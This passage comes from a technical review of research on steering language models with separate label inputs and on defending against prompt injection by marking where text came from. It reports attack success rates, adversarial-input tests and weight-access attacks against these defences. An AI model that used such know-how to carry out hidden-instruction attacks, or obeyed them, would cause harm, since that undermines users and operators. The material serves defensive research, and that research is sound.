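Castillo and colleagues tested steering by giving Mancelle-3B ordinary questions along with labels for an unrelated concept. When they asked why Kobe beef is so expensive and supplied labels for loans and mortgages, the model wrote about liquidity premiums and credit risk. Another model scored each reply from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept, and the scores were averaged over 100 concepts.

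Mancelle-3B scored 1.31. Two stronger models of similar size, Qwen2.5-3B and SmolLM3-3B, scored 1.19 and 1.21 when an instruction in the prompt named the concept. These differences are within the margin of error, and the other two models wrote more fluently, though they had trained on over 20 times as many tokens. An older model, Pythia-2.8B, reached 1.61 after the researchers fine-tuned it to follow such instructions, so strong steering doesn't require a separate input.

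The separate input made more difference when other text in the prompt worked against the steering. In three tests with adversarial input, Mancelle-3B kept 81 to 92 percent of its concept score. With the concept in the prompt, Qwen and SmolLM3 kept 19 to 51 percent, and the fine-tuned Pythia kept 33 to 85 percent. Attackers who could change the models' internal activity weakened Mancelle's steering about as much as the others'.

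These models differ in many ways besides the encoder, so the researchers also trained a smaller version, Mancelle-400M, and two models without encoders on the same data. One had about as many parameters as Mancelle-400M, and the other had the same decoder. The table shows the concept score and fluency (also scored from 0 to 2) for the strongest method that kept each model's writing fluent. For the models without encoders, that method was separate fine-tuning for each concept. General ability is an average over six tests, adjusted so that random guessing scores 0.

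| Model | Parameters, millions | Concept score | Fluency | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-400M | 412 | 1.51 | 0.85 | 0.154 |
| No encoder, similar size | 399 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.221 |
| No encoder, same decoder | 286 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.213 |

Under adversarial input, Mancelle-400M still scored between 1.25 and 1.50 for the concept, while the model of similar size scored at most 0.83. This is good evidence that the training method, rather than some other difference between the models, makes the steering strong and hard to override.

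The table also shows that Mancelle-400M has substantially lower general ability than a model with the same decoder and 126 million fewer parameters. The gap was smaller at the larger size, where Mancelle-3B scored 0.317 and a fine-tuned Pythia scored 0.338. The researchers attribute that gap to training on the same 54 billion tokens nearly ten times. Repetition does not explain the gap at 400 million parameters, because all three models repeated their data. Poor label predictions may be part of the cause. When the researchers gave Mancelle-3B the true labels for the answers instead of its own predictions, its score rose from 0.317 to 0.349. An earlier version with different fine-tuning scored 0.630 with true labels. Both scores overstate the benefit of better predictions, because true labels also reveal part of the answer.

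Labelling took 5 to 10 percent of the compute budget, and the share was that low only because the researchers reused the labels each time they repeated the data. They estimate that labelling enough text to train without repetition would take about half as much compute as pretraining.

### Labels that describe content

Mancelle's labels record what a segment contains, not where it came from. Gemma processed each segment separately, so a segment entirely within the 1934 leaflet activates the same features on the museum's page as on the party's. The channel would protect a label that distinguished the two pages, but no label in the current vocabulary can distinguish them.

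The protection also depends on who sets the labels. When the model predicts its own labels from the text so far, whoever writes that text regains some influence. Castillo and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might exploit this, but expect it to require access to the model's internals. They ran their main robustness tests at the highest steering strength, where the chosen labels completely replace the predicted ones, so those tests do not establish whether such an attack would work.

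They also did not test whether labels change what an assistant learns from harmful documents. Their results are about controlling what a model writes, which could help contain bad behaviour even if the model still learns it.

### Separating instructions from data

Other researchers have put information about origin inside the model to stop prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a document for the model to follow. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model. It leaves the embeddings of instructions as they are and rotates those of data by 90 degrees, by taking the numbers in pairs and turning each pair (a, b) into (−b, a). The word "delete" is then represented differently in a user's request and in an email the user wants summarised.

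The rotation adds no parameters. Zverev and colleagues applied it to six pretrained models and fine-tuned them on about 52,000 ordinary instructions, with no examples of attacks. They measured how reliably the models followed an instruction in the request but ignored the same instruction in the data. This score was 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than for models that had only text markers, with little loss of usefulness. Averaged over the models, attack success rates fell on all four tests with instructions hidden in documents, in one case from 14.7 to 4.9 percent. The results were mixed when the user was the attacker.

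To check that the rotation was responsible, the researchers removed it only from the hidden instructions. The model then followed those instructions almost twice as often.

*Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) distinguishes four origins of text: the operator's instructions, the assistant's earlier words, the user's input and outside documents. The application already has the source of each piece of text, so it can label every token without judging the content. The model adds a learned signal for the origin to each token and learns to attend less to outside documents when it writes. After fine-tuning, almost no attacks succeeded on four test collections, and the model followed ordinary instructions about as well as before.

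Penman leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains small adapters that alter its internal activity only where the software has marked the text. With a mark meaning "do not execute instructions in this span", the separation score of a 9-billion-parameter model rose from 24.3 to 98.8 percent. Attackers with access to the weights still succeeded on 72 percent of items, but further training against such attacks reduced this to 14 percent.

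Such marks can override the text. When Penman marked a program in another language as Python and asked the model to copy it, the model rewrote the program in Python. A wrong mark for framing could override the text just as strongly. Penman also trained adapters to respond to written descriptions. The model could find passages marked with descriptions it had not seen in training, but it did not learn the new behaviours those descriptions called for. A model might likewise recognise that a passage is marked "propaganda" without treating it any differently.

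All three methods were added to models after pretraining. Zverev and colleagues note that learning separate embeddings from the start would require text with every token's role marked, which web data lacks. The distinction between instructions and data is also too coarse for the museum's page, where the curator's words and the party's would both count as data.

### A proposal for provenance and framing labels

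A developer could adapt Mancelle's design to carry provenance and framing. What follows is a proposal, not something Castillo and colleagues have built.

Part of the record already exists for the corpus that Mancelle was trained on. The corpus's page, Hugging Face's *fineweb edu*, lists an address, a crawl and a source file for each document, though the date column is empty in the preview. Fan and colleagues have also labelled documents from this corpus by topic and format. A developer would still need to label each passage's author and framing. The leaflet on the museum's page might be labelled "author: party office", "publisher: museum" and "framing: evidence".

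Segments would have to end where the speaker changes instead of after every 128 tokens. Castillo and colleagues did something similar in fine-tuning, starting a new segment whenever the conversation switched between user and assistant. The labelling model would also have to read the whole page, so that the leaflet's label could reflect the curator's condemnation at the end.

Training the decoder to use the framing label inside the leaflet is harder, because the words are the same whether the museum or the party publishes them. Splicing could teach the model that propaganda follows a propaganda label, but not that the museum's copy serves a different purpose from the party's.

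The developer could solve this by adding text that depends on the label. For example, some training examples could contain only the leaflet, followed by a comment in the assistant's voice like those of Minder and colleagues. The comment would object to the call for a boycott under the party's label and explain what the leaflet is evidence of under the museum's. Since the leaflet is identical in both cases, the model could predict the right comment only by using the label.

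When people use the model, the application would set the provenance labels for messages and retrieved documents, and the model would not be allowed to predict them. The assistant's replies would always have the same label, and post-training would tie that label to the behaviour developers want. Some training text should have no labels, so that the model also works when a text's origin is unknown. Anyone running a model with public weights could still set the labels freely.

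To find out whether the separate input helps, a developer could train four models on the same text:

- one without labels
- one with labels written in front of each passage
- one with labels in an encoder
- one with an encoder and randomly shuffled labels

After identical post-training, a tester would ask each assistant the earlier question about where to shop in the leaflet's town. The comparison includes a model with shuffled labels because an encoder adds parameters as well as information. If that model did as well as the one with correct labels, the labels themselves would not explain any improvement.
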